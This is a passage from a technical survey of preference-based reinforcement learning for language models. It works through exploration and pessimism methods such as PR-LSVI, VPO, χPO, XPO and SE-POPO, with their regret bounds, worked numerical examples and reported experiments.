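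The number of batches does not depend on ε, but it grows with d. Xiong and colleagues set it to the smallest n that satisfies n ≥ d·log n. (They must mean the larger solution, since n = 1 always satisfies the condition.) With d = 10, this is 36 batches. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, it is about 43,800, which would take more than 800 years at the industry pace of one batch a week. If the features of sensible responses vary in only a few directions, far fewer batches would be enough.

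If the initial dataset already covers the difference between the best policy and the reference policy well, Xiong and colleagues skip the search for an enhancer and use the reference policy to generate the second response. New comparisons still help, because the main agent's responses come to resemble those of the best policy, and the data need to cover such responses.

The uncertainty has no closed form for neural networks, so developers use substitutes. Anthropic's developers compared responses from versions of Claude saved at different points in training, and Meta's also varied the sampling temperature for LLaMA 2. Another option is best-of-n sampling from the main agent, which keeps the KL divergence from that agent to at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 for n = 8. These methods make the two responses differ without moving far from the main agent, but the theorem does not cover them because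 they don't measure the uncertainty that remains after labeling.

### The eluder dimension

For reward classes that are not linear, U_t stands for the uncertainty ratio from the section on estimation, which compares two reward functions' disagreement on the new pair with their disagreements on earlier ones. The eluder dimension for reward differences, as Wang and colleagues state it, is the largest possible value of

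Σ_t min{1, U_t²}

over all sequences of T prompts and pairs. It is the total surprise that the least convenient sequence of comparisons can produce. Write d_E for this number. For linear rewards, the determinant argument bounds d_E by 2d·log(1 + T/(dλ)), up to a constant inside the logarithm.

The rest of the regret proof needs no linearity. A learner whose loss in each round is at most of order β·min{1, U_t} has regret of order β·√(d_E·T), by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For a finite class of N functions, β is of order √(log(NT/δ))/γ, so the regret is of order

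√(d_E·T·log(NT/δ))/γ.

In the linear bound, one factor of √d comes from the confidence radius and the other from the potential argument. Here log N replaces the first d, and d_E replaces the second.

log N and d_E can differ greatly. Suppose there are a million responses besides a baseline response with reward 0, and each candidate reward function gives reward 1 to one of the million and 0 to all others. The class has a million members, so log N is only 13.8 and the confidence radius is small. Now suppose the learner compares each response with the baseline in turn. Two candidates whose rewarded responses are both untested agree on every earlier pair but differ by 1 on the pair that tests one of those responses. With λ = 1, nearly every new pair therefore adds 1 to the sum, so d_E is at least 999,999. The class is easy to fit but very hard to explore, because comparing two poor responses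 gives no hint of which response is good. Language models avoid the worst of this problem only to the extent that similar responses have similar rewards. Wang and colleagues also prove guarantees without d_E for the KL-regularised objective, where the reference policy already gives every response some probability.

### Randomisation and fewer labels

The most uncertain pair of policies is hard to compute. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) points out that dynamic programming, the standard way to compute a good policy step by step, does not apply to a search over pairs. Keeping a list of candidate policies is no easier, because there can be exponentially many even when there are few states and actions.

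Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, replaces the search with noise. In each round it adds Gaussian noise to the estimated reward weights, with covariance proportional to V_t⁻¹, so the noise is large in directions where the labels have provided little information. It also adds noise to its estimates of future reward, then computes the best policy for the noisy estimates by ordinary dynamic programming. Some of the noisy estimates are too high for poorly understood trajectories, so the learner tries those trajectories, as an optimistic learner would.

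Wu and Sun use the policy from the previous round as the opponent, as Li and Yan also did two years later. The opponents' total regret is then the main policies' regret shifted by one round, so Wu and Sun only need to bound one of them and double it. In linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions are both linear in known features, they prove that regret grows more slowly than T and that the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. They describe their method as the first with both properties, even for small state spaces.

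PR-LSVI also saves labels. It computes how much two reward vectors drawn from the noise distribution differ, on average, in how they compare the two trajectories, and requests a label only when this average exceeds a threshold. If the noise has scale s, the average difference is 2s·U/√π, or about 1.13·s·U.

The number of labels then has a ceiling that does not depend on T. Xiong and colleagues quote a version of the potential lemma by which the uncertainty of a labelled pair can exceed c at most

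(3d/log(1 + c²))·log(1 + 1/(λ·log(1 + c²)))

times. With d = 10 and λ = 1 this is 229 labels for c = 0.5 and about 13,900 for c = 0.1, even in a million rounds. Skipped rounds add regret in proportion to the threshold. Halving the threshold halves this part of the regret and roughly quadruples the ceiling on labels, and at a threshold of order 1/√T the ceiling is of order T, so nothing is saved. Wu and Sun show that their trade-off between regret and labels is near-optimal. For more general reward and transition classes they use Thompson sampling, which draws a whole model from its posterior distribution in each round. The guarantee there is for regret averaged over a prior, and it uses another version of the eluder dimension.

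The learner can also choose the prompts. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, 2024) selects those where a label is most informative, and the suboptimality of its final policy is of order 1/√T after T labels. A learner that picks prompts uniformly at random can end up with a policy whose suboptimality stays constant. Random draws from a finite list eventually reach every prompt, so this difference presumably arises when informative prompts are rare relative to the label budget. For example, if only one prompt in a million provides information about some direction of the reward, 1,000 random draws will miss that prompt 99.9% of the time.

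### Turning comparisons into numerical rewards

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) converts comparisons into scores to reuse an existing algorithm. The learner compares new trajectories with a fixed one. As shown earlier, the share of comparisons that a trajectory wins gives an estimate of its reward relative to the fixed one. A standard algorithm that tolerates small errors can treat this estimate as the observed reward and explore through its own optimism.

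The conversion needs more labels when the true difference is larger. Estimating a difference of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 425 comparisons. Estimating a difference of 5 at the same precision takes about 15,000, because nearly all the labels are the same. A learner with a reward class need not repeat this for every trajectory, since each label also gives information about other trajectories. But using a fixed baseline brings back the problem in Li and Yan's second example, so the method needs many labels if the baseline is very poor.

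According to Wu and Sun, the reduction can be computationally efficient if the underlying algorithm is. They also note that it guarantees a good final policy but does not bound the regret during learning. When only the final policy matters, the reduction suggests that learning from comparisons is harder than learning from scores mainly because each label carries less information.

### Collecting the pairs before asking for labels

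Like Σ_D, V_t depends only on the pairs, so a learner can identify informative comparisons before anyone labels them. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) use this property in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner first gathers exploratory trajectories, then obtains labels for them, and finally fits the reward and computes a policy.

For linear rewards and known transitions, the potential argument shows why this works. Let the learner repeatedly choose the two policies with the largest U among all policies, add their feature difference to V_t and move on without a label. Uncertainty only falls as V_t grows, so after n pairs the largest remaining U² is at most the average of the earlier ones, which is at most 2d·log(1 + n/(dλ))/n. Raters then label the n pairs, and the learner returns the policy π̂ that is best under the plain estimate. Since π̂ has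 the highest estimated value,

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ β·U(π\*,π̂) ≤ β·√(2d·log(1 + n/(dλ))/n).

This again gives d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, up to logarithms. The learner's data collection produces the all-policy coverage that an offline theorem would have to assume, so the final step needs neither a bonus nor a penalty. The pairs are also fixed before the labels arrive, so the simpler error bound for fixed datasets applies. Maximizing the determinant of V_t is known in classical experimental design as D-optimal design, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists several recent methods that adapt it to preference data.

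When the transitions are unknown, the learner has to run policies to find out which states they lead to. These runs use no labels, and in a simulator they may be easy to collect. Zhan and colleagues prove that their method needs less human feedback than earlier ones when rewards are linear and transitions are unknown. The learner can also use the same trajectories for several reward functions, for instance if two groups of raters have different preferences.

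The drawback of fixing the design in advance is that early labels cannot guide later comparisons. In the example with A, B and C, the fixed design keeps collecting labels on B even after A is clearly better, when an adaptive learner would stop. The method is also no easier to compute. Wu and Sun observe that it still relies on finding the most uncertain pair of policies, for which they know of no efficient procedure.

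## Putting optimism or pessimism into the training loss

The margins in the earlier methods require either rewards that are linear in fixed features or a search over pairs of functions in a class, and neither is possible with a large neural network. One can still define a confidence set as all settings of the network's weights whose likelihood is close to the best. But to use that set, a pessimistic learner must find the setting that gives the lowest value to each policy it considers, which means training one large network inside the training of another. Flexible networks can also fit the labels equally well while giving very different rewards to responses outside the data. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) write in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that confidence intervals for arbitrary networks are extremely difficult to construct, and that standard methods for training language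 models on preferences therefore use neither optimism nor pessimism.

Around the end of May 2024, four groups proposed nearly the same workaround for this problem. They dropped the confidence set and added one term to the training loss to push the estimate up or down. All four started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023.

### The policy as its own reward function

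DPO does without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the Gibbs policy, which with the prompt written out reads

R(x,a) = (1/η)·[log(π_R(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + log Z(x)].

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a difference:

R(x,a) − R(x,b) = (1/η)·[log(π_R(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − log(π_R(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))].

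Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels depend only on this difference. One can therefore put the right-hand side into the likelihood and train the policy directly. For each pair in which a⁺ beat a⁻, the DPO loss contains the term

−log σ((1/η)·[log(π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)) − log(π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x))]).

A language model's log-probability for a response takes little compute to find because it is the sum of the model's log-probabilities for the tokens. If η = 10 and the better of two responses wins 62% of comparisons, their rewards differ by 0.5. The loss is then lowest when the policy has multiplied the reference policy's odds of the better response by e⁵, or about 148.

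DPO combines maximum-likelihood reward estimation and computing the Gibbs policy for that estimate into a single step. It is therefore the greedy method on fixed data, and it has no protection against overrating a response that won a comparison by chance.

### One term with two signs

Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO) adds such protection. Let J\*(R) be the highest KL-regularised value that any policy could reach if R were the true reward. This is the value of the Gibbs policy, (1/η)·E[log Z(x)]. With "loss" standing for minus the log-likelihood of all labels, VPO picks the reward function that minimises

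- loss(R) − α·J\*(R) when new comparisons will follow,
- loss(R) + α·J\*(R) when the data are fixed.

The weight α > 0 sets the strength of the bias. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, the first version favors one under which some policy can earn a high expected reward, and the second favors one under which no policy can. In reinforcement learning with numerical rewards, the optimistic version goes back at least to 1982, when Kumar and Becker proposed biasing the estimate towards higher rewards.

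With comparisons, the idea fails unless the level of the rewards is fixed. Adding a constant c to every reward leaves the loss unchanged and raises J\*(R) by c, so the optimistic learner could keep lowering its objective by increasing c, without learning anything. Cen and colleagues choose a fixed calibration policy π_cal and allow only reward functions whose average over prompts and responses from π_cal is zero. In the linear method, the vector v fixed the reward level.

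The condition also makes J\*(R) computable. Average the formula for R(x,a) over responses from π_cal. The left side is then zero, so

J\*(R) = (1/η)·E[log Z(x)] = −(1/η)·E_cal[log(π_R(a|x)/π_ref(a|x))].

The part with π_ref doesn't depend on the policy being trained and drops out. The learner minimises

DPO loss + (α/η)·E_cal[log π(a|x)] online, and
DPO loss − (α/η)·E_cal[log π(a|x)] offline.

The method needs only the comparisons and samples from π_cal. The online version makes those samples less likely under the policy, which moves the policy away from π_cal, while the offline version makes them more likely. Since every policy is the Gibbs policy of some allowed reward function, the learner can search over policies without constraints.

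For example, in the dataset from the section on pessimism, response A beat B in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, and C beat B in their only comparison. Suppose the reference policy gives all three responses equally often, π_cal always gives B, and η = 1. If nothing limits the rewards, the DPO loss keeps falling as C's reward rises, so training pushes the policy towards always giving C based on a single label.

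For offline VPO, take α = √1001, or about 32. Raising C's reward slightly raises J\* by that amount times π(C), the probability that the policy gives C. At the minimum this cost balances the pull of C's single label:

1 − σ(R(C) − R(B)) = α·π(C).

The left side is below 1, so π(C) is below 1/32. Solving this with the matching condition for A gives 66% for A, 31% for B and 3% for C. If C had won all 10 comparisons with B, its share would be 18%, and after 100 wins it would be 57%. The added term acts like an uncertainty penalty that shrinks with data, although the learner never computes a margin. If the sign is reversed, both terms push C's reward up, and an online learner tries C next.

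### Pessimism without a confidence set

The offline version is close to the pessimism of FREEHAND, which maximises the lowest value over a confidence set. J\*(R) is itself a maximum over policies, so offline VPO solves a problem of the form "minimise over R, maximise over π". The value of a fixed policy is linear in R, and for a fixed R it is strongly concave in π. Cen and colleagues use these two facts to swap the order, and find that the learned policy maximises

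min over R of { J(R,π) + (1/α)·loss(R) },

where J(R,π) is the KL-regularised value of π if R is the reward. An adversary chooses the reward function that is worst for the policy, but it pays for every bit of fit to the labels that it gives up. FREEHAND's sharp cutoff on the likelihood has become a price.

For linear rewards and α = √n, Cen and colleagues prove a suboptimality bound of order 1/√n. The bound contains the coverage norm of the best policy, as in pessimistic MLE, and a second norm that measures how well the data cover the difference between the learned policy and π_cal. If the learned policy relies on a direction without data, the second norm can grow like √n and make the bound useless, so the theorem as stated needs more than single-policy coverage.

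Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, study the same kind of max-min problem and obtain a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of the policy used for comparison. A short version of the argument shows why this is possible. Measure all rewards from a baseline policy, let R₀ be the truth, and let L(R) = loss(R) − loss(R₀). The learned policy π̂ maximises

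F(π) = min over R of { J(R,π) + L(R)/α }.

The truth is one of the adversary's options and has L(R₀) = 0, so F(π̂) is at most J(R₀,π̂). It is also at least F(π) for any other policy π. Hence

J(R₀,π) − J(R₀,π̂) ≤ max over R of { J(R₀,π) − J(R,π) − L(R)/α }.

Only π appears on the right. The KL terms cancel in the difference, which leaves the error that R makes about the lead of π over the baseline. This error is at most C(π)·e, where C(π) is the coverage coefficient from FREEHAND, computed on the observed pairs, and e is the root-mean-square error of R on the same pairs. For a finite class of N functions, the earlier likelihood argument gives L(R) ≥ γ²n·e² − 2·log(N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking the worst possible e, the loss is at most

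α·C(π)²/(4γ²n) + 2·log(N/δ)/α.

Both terms fall as 1/√n when α = √n. The best choice of α gives a bound of C(π)·√(2·log(N/δ)/(γ²n)), the same order as the bound for FREEHAND. Offline VPO with linear rewards solves the same problem, so the extra norm in its theorem probably comes from the proof, not the method.

Turning the max-min problem into a DPO-like loss again requires swapping the max and the min. The swap is valid when the reward class is convex, such as a linear class with bounded weights. The rewards that a neural network of fixed size can express don't form a convex set, so for language models the loss only approximates the problem in the theorem.

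### Why a supervised loss helps

Liu, Lu and colleagues suggest using the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. The added term then becomes −(α/η) times the average of log π(a⁺|x), which is a multiple of the loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training a model on example answers. This explains their subtitle, *Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer*.

Practitioners had already found uses for such a term. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose a policy initially gives the preferred and rejected responses 10% of the time each, and training lowers these rates to 1% and 0.01%. The preferred response is now 100 times as likely as the rejected one, which lowers the loss, but 19% of the probability has moved to other responses, perhaps ones no rater saw. Cen and colleagues describe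 two earlier fixes. Pal and colleagues observed that DPO can make preferred answers less likely and added a penalty for this, and Pang and colleagues added a supervised term to improve results on reasoning tasks. The max-min argument gives these fixes a statistical justification, though only for the exact problem and with a suitable weight.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) change the regulariser instead. Their paper, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation because it grows only with the logarithm of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x). A policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on a response that rarely appears in the data and incur only a small penalty.

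The error that matters grows much faster. Suppose both responses in each pair come from π_ref, and let e be the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences. Define the average ratio

M(π) = E_π[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the predicted lead of π over π_ref is at most √M(π)·e. A penalty that is meant to cover this error should therefore grow with M(π). The chi-squared divergence does, since it equals (M(π) − 1)/2 when one defines it with a factor of one half. Huang, Zhan and colleagues add this divergence to the KL divergence and maximise

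E[R] − (1/η)·[χ²(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

Write z for the ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x). Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|x) to zero gives

R(x,a) = (1/η)·(z + log z) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels when the rewards of two responses are subtracted, as log Z(x) does in DPO. The new method, χPO, is therefore DPO with the link function log z replaced by z + log z. The log z term keeps every probability above zero, so any reward difference corresponds to some policy. χPO also clips the predicted reward difference at 2R_max.

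The table shows the effect of the change on an example with two responses to one prompt, where the less common response's estimated reward is 1 higher than the other's. It lists how often the trained policy gives the less common response in two cases. In the first, the reference policy gives that response 0.1% of the time, so the estimate rests on very few labels. In the second, the reference policy gives it 5% of the time.

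| Penalty | Reference gives it 0.1% | Reference gives it 5% |
|---|---|---|
| KL, η = 10 | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| KL, η = 1 | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| χ² and KL, η = 10 | 0.9% | 40% |

With a weak KL penalty, the policy follows both estimates almost completely. In the first case, its KL divergence from the reference is only 6.4, while M(π) is about 916. A stronger KL penalty lowers the probability of the doubtful response, but also that of the well-supported one. With the chi-squared term, a response's probability grows roughly in proportion to its estimated reward rather than exponentially, so the policy can use the well-supported estimate without concentrating on the doubtful response.

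The proof uses the usual three-part split of the loss. The dangerous part is the overestimate of the learned policy π̂, which is at most √M(π̂)·e. Since 2uv ≤ u² + v² for any two numbers, this is at most M(π̂)/(2η) + ηe²/2. The chi-squared penalty has already charged π̂ the first of these amounts, up to a constant of 1/(2η). What remains depends on M(π\*) for the policy π\* with which one compares. With η of order √M(π\*)/e, the total is of order √M(π\*)·e. For a finite class Π of policies, Huang, Zhan and colleagues obtain a loss in expected reward of order

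V_max·e^(2R_max)·√(M(π\*)·log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where V_max limits the reward differences that policies in the class can imply. This is a single-policy guarantee for a method that trains one network on one loss. The best η depends on M(π\*), which a developer doesn't know, so in practice η needs tuning.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization

The simplest way to use DPO online is to draw two responses from the current policy, have them labelled, retrain on all the data and repeat. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) calls this passive exploration and shows that it can fail in an example with one prompt and two responses, where the reference policy rarely gives the better response. For η above about 11.5, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½·e^(η/8) rounds loses at least 1/8. For η = 100, that is about 134,000 rounds.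 When this happens, the learner never sees the better response in those rounds, so it gets no label that would make that response more likely.

Their method, XPO, changes the loss by one term. In each round the learner draws one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, obtains a label, and then minimises

DPO loss + α·Σ_i log π(b_i|x_i),

where b₁, b₂ and so on are the responses drawn from π_ref so far. At the end it picks its best policy with validation data. The loss is nearly that of online VPO with π_cal = π_ref, but the second response now comes from π_ref as well.

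Lowering the probability of known responses is a form of optimism, as the policy's implied reward shows. Let h_π(x,a) = (1/η)·log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) be the reward that a policy π implies. By the formula for J\*, the best value under this reward minus the average reward of π_ref is (1/η)·E[KL(π_ref ‖ π)]. This is large exactly when π gives low probability to the reference policy's responses. The added term therefore selects, among policies that fit the labels, one whose implied reward allows a large improvement over π_ref.

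The proof starts from an exact identity. For the best policy π\*, the true reward minus h_π\* is the same for every response to a prompt and equals the best attainable value there. It follows that for any policy π,

J(π\*) − J(π) = E_ref[h_π − h_π\*] + { E_π[h_π − R] − E_ref[h_π − R] }.

The bonus pushes down the first term. The braces contain the error in the implied lead of π over π_ref. XPO draws one response from each of π and π_ref, rather than both from the current policy, because comparing the two responses measures that lead. The proof still has to rule out the case where the error stays small on all earlier policies but is large on each new one.

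That can happen only a limited number of times if the policies overlap enough. Xie and colleagues measure the overlap by the coverability coefficient,

C_cov = min over μ of max over π and τ of d^π(τ)/μ(τ),

where d^π(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under π, and μ is any distribution over trajectories. It is the coverage ratio that the best possible dataset would have for the whole policy class. The learner needs neither this dataset nor μ, only the fact that a good μ exists. With one prompt and two responses, the uniform distribution gives a ratio of at most 2, even if π_ref gives the better response once in a million times and has a coverage ratio of a million. For a class of ten policies, an equal mixture of them shows that C_cov is at most 10. For free text with no restriction on the policies, the only general limit is the number of possible responses.

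The guarantee needs two further assumptions. The class Π must contain the best policy, and no policy in it may have a log-ratio log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) larger than ηV_max in size. With a suitable α, the suboptimality of the final policy after T comparisons is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

(V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√(C_cov·log(|Π|T/δ)·log²(T)/T).

Reaching ε thus takes on the order of C_cov·log|Π|/ε² comparisons if the other factors are fixed, but those factors are substantial. With R_max = V_max = 1, C_cov = 2, a million policies, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and the unknown constant set to one, T is about 670 million. The log²(T) term alone contributes a factor of more than 400.

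The important difference between XPO and VPO is how their bounds depend on η. For features of length at most 1, weights of length at most B and π_cal = π_ref, Cen and colleagues prove a regret bound of order e^(2B + ηB)·√(dT) for VPO. According to Li and Yan, the best value of 1/η for InstructGPT was around 0.01 to 0.02, so η was about 50 to 100. With η = 50 and B = 1, the factor e^(ηB) is about 5 × 10²¹. XPO's bound has no such factor, and letting η grow with T even gives a guarantee for expected reward without a KL penalty.

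Xie and colleagues also treat a response as a sequence of steps, one per token. In this view, DPO implicitly fits the reward still to come after each token. The argument covers any problem in which actions have deterministic effects, even if the learner doesn't know those effects in advance. It does not cover problems with random effects, such as a user's replies in a conversation, because the identity for π\* then fails for single trajectories.

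The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the loss. This assumption is restrictive because the bonus makes the loss non-convex even when the implied rewards are linear in known features. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as η grows, but their guarantee improves most on earlier ones when η is large.

### An objection to the choice of pairs

Li and Yan use the two small examples from the last section, in which optimistic learners keep making uninformative comparisons, to criticize these methods. The first example applies to VPO, and the second to the sampling rule used by XPO and by SELM, a similar method by Zhang and colleagues.

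The proof for the first example, in which A is the only good response, considers the rounds before A first appears in a comparison. During these rounds, the likelihood depends only on the difference between the rewards of B and C, so the data don't constrain A's reward and the bonus determines it. Because π_cal gives A most of the time, the bonus is largest when A has reward 0 and the better of B and C has reward R_max. The resulting Gibbs policy gives A with probability below e^(−ηR_max). The chance that A appears among the next two draws is at most twice this, so A can remain unsampled for about ½·e^(ηR_max) rounds. Any positive value of the weight α leads to the same choice of rewards, so tuning the bonus doesn't help.

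This is compatible with VPO's √T regret bound, because the exponential factor makes the bound larger than T over the whole period. XPO avoids this problem because π_ref produces A a third of the time.

XPO's sampling rule performs poorly in the second example. Nearly every comparison is between a good response and a very poor one from π_ref, and the good one wins. When all labels agree in this way, the bonus sets the rewards of both good responses to R_max, so the policy gives them equally often although one is better by 2. The loss stays constant for up to ½·e^(R_max) rounds. Again, this doesn't contradict XPO's bound, which falls below 1 only after more than e^(4R_max) rounds. But it shows that some exponential dependence on R_max is unavoidable with this sampling rule. The period of constant loss is about 11,000 rounds for R_max = 10, but only one round for R_max = 1. The objection therefore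 matters mainly for prompts on which raters are almost unanimous.

The remedy is to let the calibration policy move as well. After comparing responses from the previous policy π_(t−1) and the current policy π_t, Li and Yan's learner chooses the next reward function by likelihood plus α_t·J\*, with rewards measured from the average of π_t. The loss in round t is at most the sum of two terms:

- the log-likelihood of the current estimate minus that of the truth, divided by α_t,
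- the predicted lead of π_t over π_(t−1) minus its true lead.

For a bandit with A responses, the first term is at most of order A·R_max·log(T)/α_t. The second term concerns the two policies whose responses the raters compare in that round, so the labels tend to correct a wrong optimistic prediction. With VPO, optimism about the lead over π_cal could remain untested.

The regret exponent (1+η)/(1+2η) corresponds to a sample complexity of order 1/ε^(2+1/η). This is 1/ε³ for η = 1 but only 1/ε^2.02 for η = 50, so the slower rate makes little difference at InstructGPT's settings. The bound assumes that when raters clearly prefer one response to another, π_ref gives the preferred response at most κ times less often than the other. Regret then grows with κ^(1/η). If κ is a million and η is 50, this factor is 1.3, whereas in the second example XPO's rule can lose a constant amount per round for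 up to κ rounds. Li and Yan conjecture that no method can remove the exponential factors without a slower rate in T. Their analysis covers a single list of A responses without prompts, and the regret bound grows at least as A², so it gives no usable estimate for free text.

### Experiments on language models

Cen and colleagues first tested VPO on simulated bandits with ten responses and random rewards. On fixed data, its suboptimality was consistently lower than that of the plain estimate. Online, its regret was slightly higher than the plain estimate's over the first 100 rounds and lower later, as expected from a learner that explores more early on.

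The offline test of VPO with language models used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each training question's correct answer was paired with each of three wrong ones, and the models trained were Flan-T5-XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 chat. VPO reached higher accuracy on the 1,172 test questions than DPO and IPO, another method that trains the policy directly. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. This supports the claim that the added term limits over-optimisation. But the correct answer won every comparison, so the labels had no Bradley-Terry noise and the likelihood had no maximum at finite rewards. In that case almost any regulariser that stops the implied rewards from growing might help, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of pessimism from that of regularisation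 in general.

The online experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise. A small PaLM 2 model wrote the summaries, and a larger one judged them in place of human raters. VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more during training than that of online DPO, and more so with α = 0.1 than with α = 0.01, but it ended higher. The larger α also did better in direct comparisons with online DPO. This fits the theory, in which performance suffers early and improves later, though testing two values of α gives little evidence about the best setting.

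In the preprint of *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) tested XPO by training a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters in three rounds. Each round used a large batch of prompts, and another model labelled the pairs of responses. The baseline was the same procedure with α = 0. They also evaluated an existing model from the same starting point, whose developers had compared the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, four times as many responses as XPO used.

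| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Best against worst of eight | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

The first two columns show chat benchmarks, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. XPO leads DPO by 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 on Arena-Hard, but Xie and colleagues warn that scores on both can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so these leads could be due to chance. On GSM8K, DPO fell from 77.8 after the first round to 72.9 after the third, while XPO stayed between 75.5 and 76.6. The experiment is also not a test of the theorem about how the loss falls with T, because it has only three rounds and measures benchmark scores rather than the KL-regularised objective. The 2025 conference version omits the experiment and describes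 its focus as purely theoretical.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, return to a separate reward model and drop the KL penalty altogether. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary reward model and trains it further to minimise

[value of the best-of-n policy for R − value of a reference policy] + weight × loss(R),

with both values computed under R. No other reward function would select responses with a higher average R from the same n draws, so best-of-n sampling already solves the policy's side of the max-min problem, and only the reward model needs training. In each step the learner lowers the reward of the response that currently wins, relative to a reference response, as far as the labels allow.

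On TL;DR, best-of-n summaries chosen with the ordinary reward model won 32.0% of comparisons with human-written ones, and those chosen with the pessimistic reward model won 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also optimised a policy against the pessimistic model using PPO with no KL penalty. The policy ended far from the data in KL divergence, but it generally did as well as or better than DPO, χPO and the method of Liu, Lu and colleagues. On a dataset of film reviews with a known true reward, it scored significantly higher than the baselines.

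Xu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is too pessimistic about some good policies and not pessimistic enough about some bad ones. Huang, Zhan and colleagues reached the second conclusion theoretically. Best-of-n sampling cannot move far from the policy it samples from, so its gain on TL;DR from 32.0% to 39.2% shows that pessimism helps near the data. The PPO result on TL;DR tests whether a pessimistic reward can be trusted far from the data. PET's theorem gives no support for that, because it covers only best-of-n policies.

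## The exponential dependence on the range of rewards

XPO's error bound contains the factor e^(2R_max) and falls as 1/√T, so the number of comparisons it requires grows as e^(4R_max). Raising R_max from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by e¹⁶, or about 9 million. The bounds for VPO and the earlier pessimistic and optimistic methods also have exponential factors, mostly through γ, the smallest slope of the logistic function. These factors matter most when a question has one correct answer, because raters are then nearly unanimous.

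### What lopsided comparisons reveal

Consider a learner that must determine whether a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by 5 or by 6. The response wins with probability 0.9933 if the lead is 5 and 0.9975 if it is 6, so nearly every label is the same, and the learner can distinguish the two cases only by how often the opponent wins. In 2,750 comparisons, the opponent wins about 18 times if the lead is 5 and about 7 times if it is 6. If the learner chooses 6 when the opponent wins at most 11 times, and 5 otherwise, it is wrong about 5% of the time in either case. Distinguishing a lead of 0 from a lead of 1 with the same reliability takes about 45 comparisons, and distinguishing 9 from 10 takes about 150,000. At large leads, each additional point multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about e.

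The difficulty comes from comparing the two candidate responses with an opponent instead of with each other, as in Li and Yan's second example. About a dozen direct comparisons between the two candidates show which is better.

The proofs pick up the exponential factor only when they convert errors in win probabilities into errors in reward. They then divide by the smallest possible slope, because the compared responses may lie R_max apart. (Wu and colleagues have a separate factor of e^η in their bound for greedy sampling, which comes from how far a Gibbs policy can move from the reference policy and not from the labels.)

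### Regret in win probabilities

SE-POPO, short for Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization, is a method from 2025 that postpones this division until it is harmless. Its inner routine, POPO, draws one response from the current policy π_t and one from a fixed sampler π_sam, and obtains a label. The analysis measures the learner by its preference regret,

Σ_t [P(π\* beats π_sam) − P(π_t beats π_sam)],

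where π\* always gives the response with the highest reward. Against an opponent 5 points behind, choosing the response that leads by 5 over the one that leads by 6 costs a full point of reward, but only 0.004 in preference regret.

After each label, POPO selects the policy that maximises

log-likelihood + α·(the policy's predicted win rate against π_sam).

The prediction is computed from the policy's implicit reward, as in DPO. XPO applies optimism to the reward, which can be as large as R_max, while POPO applies it to a win rate, which is at most 1.

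Suppose the reward class has N members and win probabilities are linear in d known features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the preference regret is then at most of order

√(d·T·log(T/d)·log(N/δ)) + (T/η)·E[log(1/π_ref(a\*|x))],

where a\* is the best response to x. The proof has the same outline as the one for VPO. By the optimistic choice, the best policy's win rate exceeds the prediction for the chosen policy by at most a difference in log-likelihood divided by α, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. The elliptical potential argument limits how often that prediction can be badly wrong. The last term of the bound pays for the penalty, which pulls the policy away from a\*. Every error in this argument is an error in a win probability, so the slope never appears in a denominator.

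### Improving the opponent in stages

A lemma leads back to rewards. If the learner's response a leads the opponent's response b by at most 1 point, and R_max is at least 1, then

R(a\*) − R(a) ≤ 20·R_max·[P(a\* beats b) − P(a beats b)].

Action a beats b at most 73% of the time, and a\* beats b at least half the time. If a\* beats b more than 80% of the time, or a beats b less than 45% of the time, the two win probabilities differ by at least 0.05. The right side is then at least R_max, and the inequality holds trivially. Otherwise both leads over b lie between −0.5 and 1.5, where the slope of the logistic function is at least 0.149, so dividing by it adds a factor of less than 7.

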